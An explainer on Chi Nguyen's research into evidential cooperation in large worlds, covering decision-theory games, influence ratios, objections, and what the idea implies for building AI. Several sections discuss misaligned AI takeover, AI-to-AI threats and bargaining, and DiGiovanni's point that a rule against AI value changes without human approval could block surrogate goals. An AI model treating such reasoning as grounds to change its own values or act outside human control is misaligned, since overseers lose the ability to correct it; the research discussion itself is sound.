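# Chi Nguyen on evidential cooperation in large worlds and what it implies for AI

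## Chi Nguyen and the idea of cooperating without contact

Chi Nguyen is a researcher who argues that your choices can be evidence about what similar agents choose in parts of the universe you will never reach. She thinks that, if so, it may matter a good deal that AI systems, including those whose goals turn out wrong, are cooperative towards values other than their own. The underlying idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which means benefiting other agents' values because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will benefit yours. An agent's values are whatever it ultimately wants more of, such as happiness or paperclips.

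ECL was Caspar Oesterheld's idea. Nguyen began researching it in 2023. Before that, according to her profile on the forum LessWrong, she worked on hiring, community building and grantmaking at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Oesterheld informally mentored her for about half a year, according to *Acausal safety* (2025), a proposal on the funding platform Manifund for work by Nguyen, Oesterheld and their collaborator Emery Cooper. All three were at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, by August 2026, when Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The index is a set of tests of how well language models reason about questions that experiments cannot settle.

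CLR is a London charity that works to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. According to its *Transparency* page, it began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that ceased operations in 2025. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, CLR mostly researches how to reduce conflict and promote cooperation involving powerful AI systems, and it also makes grants and tries to build a community of people who care about s-risks. Nguyen has left the staff, and her views on ECL are her own. CLR's publications also include a sceptical piece, *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, in which Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should guide what humans or early AIs do.

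### A game against your own copy

The argument starts from a small game in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Will Aldred, 2024). You are playing against an exact copy of yourself. Each of you can press a button that gives you $1 or a button that gives the other player $2. Neither of you sees the other's choice before choosing, you will never interact again, nobody else will find out, and you care only about your own money. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which taking the $1 counts as "defecting" and giving the $2 counts as "cooperating".

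| | Your copy gives $2 | Your copy keeps $1 |
|---|---|---|
| **You give $2** | You get $2, your copy $2 | You get $0, your copy $3 |
| **You keep $1** | You get $3, your copy $0 | You get $1, your copy $1 |

Suppose you follow causal decision theory (CDT), the view that you should judge an act only by what it causes. Your choice doesn't affect which button your copy presses. If your copy gives, you get $3 by keeping and $2 by giving. If your copy keeps, you get $1 by keeping and nothing by giving. Keeping leaves you a dollar better off either way, so you and your copy both keep, and you each get $1.

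According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should judge an act by what you should expect to be true if you perform it. Your copy reasons exactly as you do and will reach the same answer, so the two cells of the table where your choices differ won't occur. Two copies of a deterministic computer program playing each other would likewise have to make the same choice. You should expect $2 if you give and $1 if you keep, so you should give. Functional decision theory (FDT) leads to the same choice for a different reason. Its advocates think you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever it runs. Here it runs in both you and your copy, so you are in effect choosing for both.

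Nguyen and Aldred assume that cooperating with your copy is rational and don't try to prove it. Many philosophers disagree, and causal decision theory (CDT) has a lot of academic support. In their companion piece, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections & FAQ* (2024), the researcher Sylvester Kollin sets out the case against CDT. The sharpest argument is a money pump that Oesterheld devised with Vincent Conitzer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted you would not buy, so she left at most one empty. Her predictions are right three times in four. A follower of CDT treats the contents as settled, so he must think at least one of the boxes has a 50% chance or better of holding $3. He buys that box because he expects it to be worth at least $1.50. But whichever box he picks, there is a 75% chance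 that she predicted his choice and left that box empty, so it is worth only 75 cents on average.

Suppose that the day before, the seller offers to cancel the next day's offer for 20 cents. The follower of CDT can see that he will otherwise buy tomorrow and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. This looks bad for CDT, though Kollin notes that versions of the theory on which you stick to a plan made in advance avoid the loss.

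EDT also has a problem case. Susan would like to smoke. In her world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden condition causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Most people think she should smoke. Yet smoking would be evidence that she has the condition, so EDT seems to imply that she should abstain to avoid the bad news. The standard reply is that Susan can already feel the craving, and once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the condition. Under EDT, the relevant evidence is what an act adds to everything you already know, and a raw correlation in the population may add none.

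That reply defends EDT but weakens the case for ECL, because if you already know which way you are leaning, your final choice tells you less about what your distant counterparts will do. Nguyen and Aldred grant that people can probably use only a small fraction of the influence they have in this sense.

### From copies to strangers

Nobody has an exact copy to play against, so the argument also has to work for players who are less similar to you. Nguyen and Aldred first imagine that your copy is given different-coloured shoes just before the two of you choose. It would be odd if that changed anything. The next copy split off from you a day ago and has had a slightly different day, and the one after that split off a year ago and has lived somewhere else since. Nguyen and Aldred then move to an identical twin whose upbringing differed a little, a randomly chosen human, a random intelligent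 creature from anywhere in the universe, and finally a random intelligent being of any kind, including AIs.

At each step your choice tells you less about the other player's, so you have less acausal influence over them. Acausal influence is how much your choosing an action raises the probability that the other agent does the same, with no causal link between you. It depends on the decision, so you might have a lot of it over someone in one situation and none in another. This quantity is well defined for EDT. It is less clear what FDT implies for agents who aren't exact copies, because nobody has formalised the theory well enough to say when two different procedures count as connected. Nguyen and Aldred's FAQ includes the guess that FDT's proponents at least want it to favour cooperating with near-copies, and Kollin's point that it might not.

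In the two-player game, giving earns you $2 times the chance that the other player gives if you give. Keeping earns you $1 plus $2 times the chance that the other player gives if you keep. Giving therefore earns more only when your acausal influence, the gap between those two chances, is more than one half. The gap is easily large enough with an exact copy, and surely also with the copy in odd shoes, but almost certainly not with a random alien. Nguyen and Aldred think your influence over some aliens is above zero, because successful reasoners everywhere probably converge on similar ways of thinking (they flag this as contested), but it could still be far below one half.

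What rescues the argument is numbers. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about such puzzles in 1983. Twenty people each get a letter. Replying "C" adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, and replying "D" adds $5 to your own. If everyone sends D, everyone gets $5; if everyone sends C, everyone gets $38. As before, D is better for you whatever the others do. But now your choice bears on nineteen other people at once, and for a follower of EDT it is enough that sending C raises each one's chance of sending C by 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a million other players on the same terms, the figure would be 2.5 in a million. (This treats every player as a stranger out for her own bank balance. Things get more complicated once some of the distant players want the same things you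 do.)

### A large universe

The argument needs a great many agents, and physics offers several ways they might exist. Space may be infinite, and even if it isn't, it extends far beyond the part we can observe. Eternal inflation, a popular account of the early universe among cosmologists, implies that ours is one bubble universe among many. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, there are enormous numbers of parallel branches, some of them nearly identical to ours. The argument needs only one of these to be true. Nguyen and Aldred disagree with each other about whether a large but finite universe would hold enough agents, since estimates of how rare intelligent life is vary widely. There is also less to gain from cooperating with the people most like us in other quantum branches, because they probably share our values already.

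Both ideas existed before 2017. Hofstadter had used the name "superrationality" for cooperation between people who know they think alike, and others had made the basic argument before him. The argument had seemed to have little practical use, because on Earth we usually have better evidence about what other people will do than our own choices. Oesterheld combined it with the idea of a large universe, where we have no other evidence about most agents. He called the result multiverse-wide superrationality, which was later renamed ECL. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Johannes Treutlein worked out a version of it using bargaining theory.

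Oesterheld gives an example of this cooperation. Suppose you care only about reducing involuntary suffering, and hardly any is left in your part of the universe. You can do one more unit of good by your own values. With the same effort, you can build a society with art, science and happy lives, which does a hundred units of good by the values of agents elsewhere who also care about those things. Far away, someone cares mainly about art and interesting things. Her world is full of both, but also of wars and miserable animals, which she could help while giving up little of what she values. If she thinks the way you do, your building that society is evidence that she will relieve the suffering, though neither of you will ever find out what the other did. Oesterheld admits that comparing units of good across such different agents is hard, and he assumes at this stage that it can work.

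The art lover doesn't have to be the agent you help, as long as agents like you tend to help others when they give up little by doing so, since some of those others will want what you want. For Nguyen and Aldred, the main practical implication is that it may be important to build very capable AI systems to be cooperative towards other value systems, whether or not those systems have the goals their developers intended.

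### ECL and acausal trade

People often conflate ECL with acausal trade, an older idea about bargains between parties who can't communicate. In acausal trade, I do something for you on condition that you do something for me, so each of us has to work out what the other would do, typically by simulating or predicting them. In ECL, I cooperate without conditions, and my doing so is evidence that agents who think like me are cooperating too.

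That official distinction may not be very deep. Oesterheld describes superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents are already correlated, so they don't have to model each other. One commenter on the FAQ objected that they do have to. Suppose you and a distant agent are alike except that you have started reasoning about ECL and she hasn't. Your reasoning may have broken the similarity you were relying on. To be sure it hasn't, you need to think about how she is thinking about agents like you, which looks a lot like acausal trade.

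Nguyen largely conceded the point, replying that she was "actually really confused" about how ECL and acausal trade relate and that several hours spent trying to sort it out had produced a mess. Her best attempt was that ECL relies on the correlation between your choice and the other agent's choice, while acausal trade relies on the correlation between your choice and the other agent's prediction of it. She suspected that this distinction matters in practice but isn't a fundamental difference in mechanism.

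One practical difference Nguyen mentioned between ECL and trade is that learning about the other party can be harmful in ECL. A trader wants to learn as much as possible about the other party, if only to check that it is keeping its side of the bargain. But if a distant superintelligence already knows exactly what humans did, its own choice can no longer be evidence about our actions, so it has lost its reason to be generous to us.

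The usual remedy is updatelessness, which means acting on the policy you would have chosen before you learned certain facts. Before the superintelligence learned what we did, a policy of helping agents like us would have been good evidence that we would help agents like it. An updateless superintelligence would keep following that policy afterwards. Nguyen and Aldred don't claim to have worked this out. They expect anyone who works on ECL will have to deal with either updatelessness or the question of when to stop learning about other civilisations.

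## When cooperating with distant agents would pay

In Oesterheld's game with a million strangers, cooperating is worthwhile even if it makes each of the others only very slightly more likely to cooperate. But a large universe also contains agents who want exactly what you want. You would rather these agents didn't cooperate, because they would otherwise put all their effort into the values you share. If your cooperating makes them cooperate too, they divert some of that effort to other values.

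### A million agents

Nguyen and Aldred work through an example with a million agents. Ten thousand of them, including you, want a utopia, and the other 990,000 want things you are indifferent to, such as paperclips. Each agent can defect by making $1 worth of whatever it values, or cooperate by making $3 worth and spreading it evenly over the values of all million agents, so that 1% of the $3, or 3 cents, goes towards utopia. Whichever you choose, the chance that each of the other 9,999 utopians makes the same choice rises by 0.002, and the chance that each of the remaining 990,000 agents does so rises by 0.001.

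So on average, you bring along about 20 utopians and 990 other agents. The table shows how much more money goes towards utopia as a result.

| | If you defect | If you cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Your own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| About 20 agents with your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| About 990 agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | about $21 | about $30 |

A follower of CDT counts only the top row, where defecting is better by 97 cents. A follower of EDT counts all three rows. The paperclip makers who defect when you do send you nothing, and those who cooperate when you do send only 3 cents each, but there are a lot of them.

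The lower rows matter only if you care about utopias you will never see. A reader raised this on the LessWrong copy of the explainer, and one of its authors agreed that the argument assumes you do and that ECL has much less bearing on what you should do if you don't.

### How much influence is enough

In this example, your influence over agents with other values is half your influence over agents who share yours, so the influence ratio is 0.5. Nguyen and Aldred think the two things that matter most are this ratio and how much more value agents create by cooperating than by defecting. They don't give a formula for how high the ratio has to be for cooperation to pay, but you can derive one from their set-up.

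Let f be the share of agents who have your values, and let m be the value a cooperator makes for each $1 a defector would make. In a large population your own dollar is a rounding error, so ignore it. An agent with your values is worth $1 to you if it defects and mf dollars if it cooperates. An agent with other values is worth nothing to you if it defects and mf dollars if it cooperates. Weight each group by its size and by your influence over it, and cooperating comes out ahead when

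influence ratio > (1 − mf) / (m(1 − f))

With f at 0.01 and m at 3, the threshold is about 0.33, or 0.34 if you count your own dollar in a population of a million. If your influence over agents with other values halves to 0.0005, the ratio falls to 0.25, below the threshold. Cooperating then brings in about $15, compared with $21 for defecting, so defecting is better.

When hardly anyone shares your values, the threshold is close to 1/m. You can also solve the formula for how productive cooperation must be at a given ratio. The results below assume that 1% of agents share your values.

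| Influence ratio | Value a cooperator must make for each $1 given up |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than $1.00 |
| 0.5 | more than $1.98 |
| 0.25 | more than $3.88 |
| 0.1 | more than $9.17 |
| 0.01 | more than $50.25 |

Lukas Finnveden takes a similar approach in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* (2023). He asks when you should prefer giving one unit of benefit to a random distant civilisation over giving some smaller benefit to your own values.

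Nguyen and Aldred think the gains could be large for the same reasons that trade on Earth is worthwhile. Agents are good at different things, and spending more on one project in one place brings diminishing returns. Some values are also easy to satisfy together, as in Oesterheld's example of the art lover who could relieve suffering with little loss to her art.

Large gains and a high ratio may not come together. Nguyen and Aldred point out that superintelligent AIs with goals nobody intended may have the most power to help us, but we may have hardly any acausal influence over them. We probably have a lot of influence over our near-copies in other quantum branches, but they have less power to help and already share most of our values.

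Nguyen and Aldred also say that learning your influence over everyone is smaller than you thought, by the same factor, doesn't change whether you should cooperate, provided there are enough agents. If both influences in the example were a hundred times smaller, defecting would earn $1.20, nearly all of it the dollar you make yourself, and cooperating would earn 33 cents. Cooperating starts to earn less than defecting once both influences fall to a little under a tenth of their original values. With a hundred times as many agents, defecting would again earn $21 and cooperating $30. The condition probably holds in a universe of the size Nguyen and Aldred have in mind.

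An infinite universe raises a different problem. If it contains infinitely many copies of you, the total value gained is infinite whether each copy gets $1 or $2, so by ordinary arithmetic neither outcome is better. In their FAQ, Nguyen and Aldred reply that infinity causes trouble for everyone's ethics, and that the leading proposals for dealing with it rank $2 each above $1 each.

The model has other limitations, and they acknowledge several. It gives agents with rare values too little reason to cooperate but assumes that they cooperate anyway. With the numbers above, a group of fewer than about a thousand agents would do better by defecting, because so little of each cooperator's $3 goes to the group's values. Your cooperating therefore shouldn't be evidence that its members will cooperate, but the model treats it as evidence. The model also makes cooperating more attractive as more agents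 share your values. Once a third of them do, at least $1 of your $3 goes to your values, and even a follower of CDT should cooperate. In other models, having more agents share your values can count against cooperating, because pooling effort creates more value when the agents want different things.

### Very small chances

Nguyen and Aldred argue that small influences over many agents add up to something close to certain. If you have an independent one in a thousand chance of swaying each of 990,000 agents, you will almost certainly sway between 900 and 1,100 of them. This is their reply to many people's first reaction, which is that influence this weak can't be worth acting on and that the argument sounds like Pascal's mugging. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet, and you hand it over because even a minute chance that he is honest seems to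 justify the loss. The comparison would hold if you probably influenced nobody and had a small chance of influencing everyone. Nguyen and Aldred accept that this describes someone who is nearly sure CDT is right and takes ECL seriously only because the stakes would be so high if CDT were wrong, but they don't think anyone should be that sure of CDT.

This still leaves some risk, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the FAQ noted. Agents who think alike tend to make the same mistakes, and those mistakes don't average out even across a million agents.

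The objection from cluelessness is harder to dismiss. If your choices have effects throughout a large universe, some of those effects may be bizarre, enormous and impossible to predict, and they could make cooperating harmful overall. Nguyen and Aldred answer that you would have such effects whether you worked on ECL or on farm animal welfare, so they are no special reason to avoid ECL. You might instead act as though you had no acausal influence, since you would then at least know what to do. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable with this because, by the same rule, you would ignore any possibility that left you clueless.

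The commenter on the Forum gave an example of why it might not work. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that acausal influence isn't real, in which case some action does 10^20 units of good. If it is real, the action does somewhere between −5 × 10^50 and 10^51 units, and you can't narrow that range. Your overall estimate then runs from about −5 × 10^49 to 10^50, so you are still clueless. The example supports Nguyen and Aldred's claim that the problem isn't peculiar to ECL, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to cooperate.

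### Helping someone who can't help you back

In the toy model, everybody has the same two options and can help everybody else. Real agents would be in very different positions, and an agent you can help may be unable to help you. Nguyen and Aldred begin their answer with three agents who reason alike and know it, for example three copies of one language model with nearly identical prompts. A can clap her hands, B can whirr her antenna and C can stamp her wheel, and each act gives money to one of the others.

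| Agent | If she does nothing | If she acts | What she gets if all three act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | keeps $1 | B gets $4 | $7 |
| B | keeps $1 | C gets $5 | $4 |
| C | keeps $2 | A gets $7 | $5 |

A wants C to stamp, but A can't do anything for C. And if A thinks of her choice as whether to clap, C faces a different choice. But A can also think of it as a choice between keeping money and giving it. If she would think of it that way in C's place, C probably does too, so A's giving is evidence that C will give. A gets $7 if they both give and $1 if they both keep, so she should clap, even though the money goes to B.

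Clapping is worthwhile for A even if C isn't an exact copy, as long as it raises the probability that C stamps by more than one seventh. By the same arithmetic, B needs an influence of more than a quarter over A. C needs more than two fifths over B, because C gives up $2 and could gain only $5. If the three were less alike, C would be the first to stop cooperating, and then A would have no reason to clap.

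Influence can also run in only one direction. Suppose Alice has acausal influence over Bob, Bob over Charlie, and Charlie over Alice. Nguyen and Aldred tentatively think Alice should help Charlie, who influences her, rather than Bob, whom she influences. If Alice helps the agent who influences her, that is evidence that Bob will do the same, which means helping Alice.

Outside toy examples, agents rarely face a simple choice between "keep" and "give". Nguyen and Aldred imagine a human who writes an article about ECL, and a distant agent who changes how it trains an AI so that the AI learns from a wider range of moral views. Both acts might be cooperative, but it is unclear in what sense they are the same decision. So Nguyen and Aldred suggest that both agents consider the more general question of whether to commit to helping the values of everyone who does ECL. If one agent's commitment is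 evidence that others will commit, it doesn't matter how different their later actions look.

This requires that many different agents would naturally think of the commitment, are able to make it, and are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to make it. Nguyen and Aldred are optimistic about all three. They say these assumptions are the main reason they expect differences in what agents can do to weaken the case for ECL without making it irrelevant. They also mention unpublished work that reaches the opposite conclusion.

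Agents who have made the commitment still have to settle on terms. Suppose a distant agent can pay $1 to give you $10, and you can send it any amount you like. You have to decide how much to send to make it most likely to pay, but you can't discuss it, and the two of you may not even agree on what counts as doing nothing. In Treutlein's bargaining model, agents are unsure about each other's values and circumstances and have to pick a compromise. According to his post *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, he did most of the work in 2018, so it leaves out some newer ideas about how to pick a compromise.

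One commenter on the FAQ thought the commitment argument was a "huge crux" for how common and relevant ECL is. He found it not totally implausible but doubted that a human can make the commitment in the required sense, since sincerely intending to help other values doesn't ensure that you will. Suppose that some years from now you can do something that is much better for a broad range of values than for your own, and you do it. The commenter thought it more likely that you would be deciding about that one case than carrying out an earlier commitment. Your choice would then be evidence about agents facing a similar case, not about everyone who ever considered the commitment.

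You could try to bind yourself, say by living among people with different values until you adopt some of theirs. The commenter was wary of changing his values irreversibly because of a complicated argument he might later reject. Besides, the more specific the plan, the fewer distant agents are choosing anything like it. Nguyen replied to other comments but doesn't seem to have answered this one.

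### Whom are you correlated with?

The main objection is about the influence ratio. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If "much more" meant ten times, a cooperator in the toy model would have to make over $9 for every $1 given up. More agents wouldn't help, because you would also be influencing more agents who share your values, so the ratio would stay the same. DiGiovanni thinks his doubts about ECL probably apply to advanced superintelligences too.

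Jim Buhler makes a related case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. He accepts that everyone should do ECL in theory but doubts whether it should change what anyone does. He wrote the piece in June 2023 and later posted it with warnings that it may not reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni had made the same case better.

Suppose that Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch. Her choice is surely more likely to match that of Alice before lunch than that of a random agent elsewhere in the universe who also believes in this kind of cooperation. Buhler compares this to finding two animals that look and behave exactly alike. They might have evolved separately, but they are much more likely to share an ancestor. Likewise, two agents' decisions will usually be correlated because the agents have a common origin, such as similar genes, experiences or design.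 Common origins shape values too, so agents who decide as you do will tend to share your values.

Buhler also stresses that correlations break easily. In his view, two agents must share a decision theory, have seen compatible evidence, and have processed it in similar ways, and a human might process it differently depending on her mood or on who is talking to her. This fragility weakens the case for ECL less than it might seem to. If a change of mood can break the correlation between Alice today and Alice yesterday, then her influence over people who share her values is small too. In a large enough population, her influence over agents with other values matters only relative to her influence over those who share hers. Common origins do lower that ratio.

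Buhler has a further worry, which would remain even if the ratio were high. To gain from cooperating, Alice has to know what the agents correlated with her want, and those agents may be unrepresentative of all the cooperators in the universe. If she guesses wrong, she gives up some of what she cares about and gets nothing back. Nguyen and Aldred think broad guesses are safe enough. Agents who do ECL probably want more resources and more chances to trade. They are also more likely to care about happiness and suffering than about something as local to Earth as the traditional family, though this is less likely for AIs with unintended goals.

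Their argument about the ratio relies on the idea that successful reasoners converge, which they expect whether or not there is a single correct way to reason. Buhler thinks such convergence is rare compared with common origin.

The commitment argument also matters here. An agent who wants paperclips and an agent who wants a utopia can both ask whether to help everyone who does ECL, and the question is much the same for both. If that is the decision you are making, your influence might depend very little on whether the other agent shares your values. If the commenter is right and you only ever decide about the case in front of you, the agents who face a similar case will more often have histories and values like yours.

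Nguyen personally thinks we have enough influence over agents with different values for the ratio to be above the threshold. She and Aldred take no position on this in their explainer, where they call the size of the ratio "highly contested" and a large source of uncertainty about whether ECL should change what anyone does. Convergence is a reason to think the ratio is above zero, but in their example it has to be about a third for cooperation to pay.

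## What cooperative AI could change for conflict and suffering

Even if the influence ratio is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, humans today can't do much for distant agents. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden expects our successors to know far more about what other civilisations want, and to decide what to do with a large part of the universe. In their FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred therefore advise making any powerful AI systems we build cooperative, both aligned ones, which have the goals their developers intended, and misaligned ones, which don't.

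### With and without human control

An aligned AI would cooperate with distant agents on our behalf, and some of the gains would serve our values. In their 2025 Manifund proposal, Nguyen, Oesterheld and Cooper write that handling such interactions well could multiply the value humanity creates, and that handling them badly could lose all of humanity's resources.

The reason to care whether a misaligned AI cooperates is less obvious, since an AI that wants paperclips will cooperate to get more paperclips. Finnveden's answer is that some of the civilisations it deals with will share some of our values. Those civilisations do better if the AI trades with them than if it fights them, which is good by our values even though we have lost control of our own part of the universe. The AI might also treat us better, for example by leaving humanity one solar system instead of killing everyone. But ECL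 gives it a reason to do that only if somebody far away wants civilisations like ours preserved more than they want whatever else the AI could do with a solar system.

If distant misaligned AIs are among the agents we should cooperate with, ECL implies that it is slightly good when a misaligned AI achieves its goals, which could weaken the case for preventing an AI takeover. Finnveden thinks this effect is small and would be surprised if it halved the value of preventing one. We may have little acausal influence over such AIs, and they may not care about distant places or believe in ECL.

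Nguyen and Aldred argue that we may not get the chance to leave all this to wiser successors. We might build a misaligned AI first. Even if we build an aligned one, the people in charge of it might not want it to think about ECL, or it might reason badly about a subject so unlike anything in its training. But if future people and AIs will all reach the same conclusions about ECL whatever we do, these aren't reasons to act now.

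### Why trying might be enough

Nguyen and Aldred also think that trying to build cooperative AI is a way of cooperating. Suppose a thousand civilisations sincerely try and a hundred succeed. Those hundred AIs promote the values of all thousand civilisations, including the nine hundred that failed. By trying, we join this group (a "reference class", in their terms). Our trying is also evidence that others like us are trying, which would make the group larger.

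The effort has to be genuine, because a token effort by us is evidence that civilisations like ours are also making token efforts, in which case few of them will end up with a cooperative AI. Nguyen and Aldred add that effort comes in degrees, so no sharp line separates members from outsiders.

The hundred AIs must also be willing to help civilisations that tried and failed, even those that can no longer do anything in return. Nguyen and Aldred say this holds "to a first approximation". Such willingness seems to need the kind of general commitment that the commenter on their FAQ doubted anyone could make.

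### How much it might matter

Nguyen and Aldred report three rough estimates of how much ECL matters. They measure different things, so you can't rank them or average them.

Finnveden estimates that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as important to benefit distant civilisations in general, for example by making misaligned AI behave better towards them. He doesn't estimate how important such work is without ECL. Suppose that without ECL you would value a benefit to a random civilisation at 18% of the same benefit to your own values, because its values partly overlap with yours. ECL gives you a reason to care about the other 82% too, scaled down by the influence ratio. If the ratio is a third, this adds about 27 percentage points, bringing the total to 45%, or 2.5 times the original value.

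These are Finnveden's own inputs, which he calls "terrible". He suspects he would end up in the range of 1.5 to 10 after more thought. With an influence ratio of a tenth, the multiplier would be just under 1.5, so this estimate is also vulnerable to the objection that we mostly correlate with agents who share our values. The multiplier is larger for people who start out caring less about aliens. It is about seven with a starting point of 5% and an influence ratio of a third.

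Oesterheld told Nguyen and Aldred that, by his estimate, acting on ECL is worth about as much to his values as ignoring it and having 1.5 to 5 times the resources. The comparison assumes that agents who share his values, and over whom he has strong acausal influence, get the same increase in resources.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that working out what ECL implies and building AI accordingly might be 20% as good as building an aligned AI and 20% as tractable, which multiplies to 4%. His overall guess was 5 to 10% of the value of alignment, and he thought ECL could add value on top of alignment in other ways. He later said that both 20% figures seem too low, but Nguyen and Aldred don't report new ones. At 30% each, the product would be 9%. Christiano was imagining an angel who tells us either everything we need to know about ECL or everything we need to know about alignment,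 so his ratio doesn't estimate what a year's research on either would achieve.

Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that trying to make AI engage in ECL might lower the chance of aligning it. If success with ECL is worth 10% of success with alignment, a fall of one percentage point in the chance of alignment cancels the benefit of a ten-point rise in the chance of getting ECL right. Christiano was also unsure whether anyone could build an AI that does ECL properly without already being able to align it.

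### Values that others can trade with

In March 2024, Nguyen published *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, a list of things to work on besides keeping AI under human control. One is making AI systems less "fussy", meaning that their preferences are easier to satisfy. She also uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "porous", in a somewhat broader sense than his, for values that other agents can easily satisfy or trade with. Making AI less fussy matters most if humans lose control of it, because an AI under human control would presumably act on human preferences, however fussy those are.

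Diminishing returns to resources would make an AI more willing to compromise. Suppose an AI can either accept a tenth of a region of space or fight for all of it, with a 30% chance of winning and nothing if it loses. If it values every star equally, fighting is worth three times as much to it as the deal. But if the value it gets rises with the square root of the number of stars, a tenth of the region is worth 32% of the whole, slightly more than the 30% it expects from fighting, so it takes the deal.

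An AI might also avoid fighting because it has something to lose. If cooperating guarantees that it keeps what it values, war looks much worse to it than to an AI that expects to get nothing anyway. Nguyen says several people think this is very important, but nobody has defined it precisely. She suspects that single-minded maximisers are fussier than agents with more pluralistic, common-sense preferences, though she finds that concept fuzzy too.

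It is harder to say whether we should want an AI that cares only about itself and its surroundings. Distant agents can do very little to frustrate or please it, so it has few reasons to fight them and no reason to trade with them. They can more easily offer something to an AI that cares about the whole universe, but such an AI also has more to object to. Bostrom suggested combining the advantages of both by giving an AI preferences about the whole universe that others could satisfy with very few resources.

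Nguyen doesn't claim to know how to do this. She suggests measuring current models' attitudes to risk and checking whether prompts or fine-tuning can change those attitudes in a way that carries over to new situations. She describes such ideas as "extremely dumb and simple, unlikely to work" but worth trying. She added in a reply to a comment on the FAQ that their value depends heavily on whether we have any influence over AIs we don't fully control.

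### Knowing too much to make a deal

Some deals are possible only before either party knows the outcome. Nguyen's example is risk pooling. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice and Bob each have $100 and an independent 50% chance of losing all of it. If they agree to split whatever is left evenly, each still expects $50 on average, but the chance of ending up with nothing falls from 50% to 25%. The deal is therefore worth making for anyone who strongly wants to avoid losing everything.

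Now suppose Alice can find out beforehand whether she will lose her money. She then has a reason to sign only if she will lose it, in which case Bob can expect only $25 from the deal. So if Bob knows that Alice has found out, he refuses, and they lose an agreement that was good for both of them.

On Earth, Alice might get away with looking in secret. Nguyen thinks this would be very difficult in acausal cooperation, though she leaves the details out of her list. Presumably a distant agent who reasons about you would also work out whether someone in your position would have looked. She worries that humans with a superhuman AI to consult will ask it too much too quickly and ruin their chances of cooperating. Finnveden suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent.

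In replying to the comment on the FAQ, Nguyen describes a case where this could matter, in which two civilisations don't yet know whether they will manage to align their AIs. Each could promise to devote some of its resources to the other's values if it succeeds and the other fails. A civilisation that already knows it has succeeded is like Alice when she learns that her money is safe. Nguyen is unsure whether we would have to make the promise before we know the outcome. If updatelessness works as some people hope, a civilisation could recognise afterwards that promising would have been the right policy, and act on it then. On some views of updatelessness, true information never harms an agent who responds to it rationally. Nguyen finds this somewhat plausible but wouldn't bet on it.

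### Redirecting threats

Bargaining can also fail when the parties are well informed. A buyer willing to pay $60 and a seller willing to accept $40 may both bluff about their limits and fail to make a deal. AIs could fail in the same way with far more at stake. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If there is a delay before either can check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand, committing them to a conflict neither wanted.

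A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off however the bargaining goes. The parties don't have to agree on what would be fair, and they can keep making the same incompatible demands, as long as they make the outcome less bad if bargaining fails.

One example is a surrogate goal, which CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces to unpublished work Oesterheld did there in 2016. Suppose B demands 100 units of resources from A and threatens to create a great deal of suffering, which A wants to prevent, if A refuses. Carrying out the threat would use up 10 units of B's resources. A gives in 70% of the time, so B expects to gain 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 = 67 units.

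Before any threats arrive, A builds a successor with the added goal that nobody compute a certain meaningless number. The successor is exactly as likely to give in to a threat to compute the number as to a threat to create suffering. If B loses only 9 units by computing the number, it now expects to gain 67.3 units by threatening that instead. A's side still gives in 70% of the time, but in the other 30% of cases B computes the number, which causes no suffering.

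B has to believe that the successor will give in as often as before. If the successor gave in only half the time because A felt safe, B would expect 45.5 units from the new threat and would go back to the old one. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, where people take more risks once they have insurance. If the other side expects you to bargain harder because conflict has become less harmful to you, it may refuse to take part.

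He gives another example in which the agents change what happens after bargaining fails. A demands a 50% share of the values that a new superintelligence will have. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Their demands are incompatible, so B sets it off. They could instead keep the same demands but agree that, if the demands clash, each will try to take over without using a doomsday device. Both are then better off, and neither has given up any bargaining power.

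DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably do things like this without our help, but he worries that people or early AIs might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

Nguyen thinks safe Pareto improvements are most valuable when humans control the AI, because the side that adopts one gets a large share of the benefit. If we lose control, we might still want the AI to accept these improvements when it bargains with distant AIs that share our values.

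### Spite and other accidents

Surrogate goals wouldn't work on a threatener who enjoys doing harm, because they rely on the threatener preferring not to carry out the threat. Later in her list, Nguyen covers spite, which is wanting other agents' preferences frustrated for its own sake. She thinks an AI could pick this up from human ideas about justice, because many people value punishment even when it does no good. As a cherry-picked example, she mentions that GPT-4 recommended 6.3 billion years of solitary confinement for Hitler, if we could revive him and keep him alive forever.

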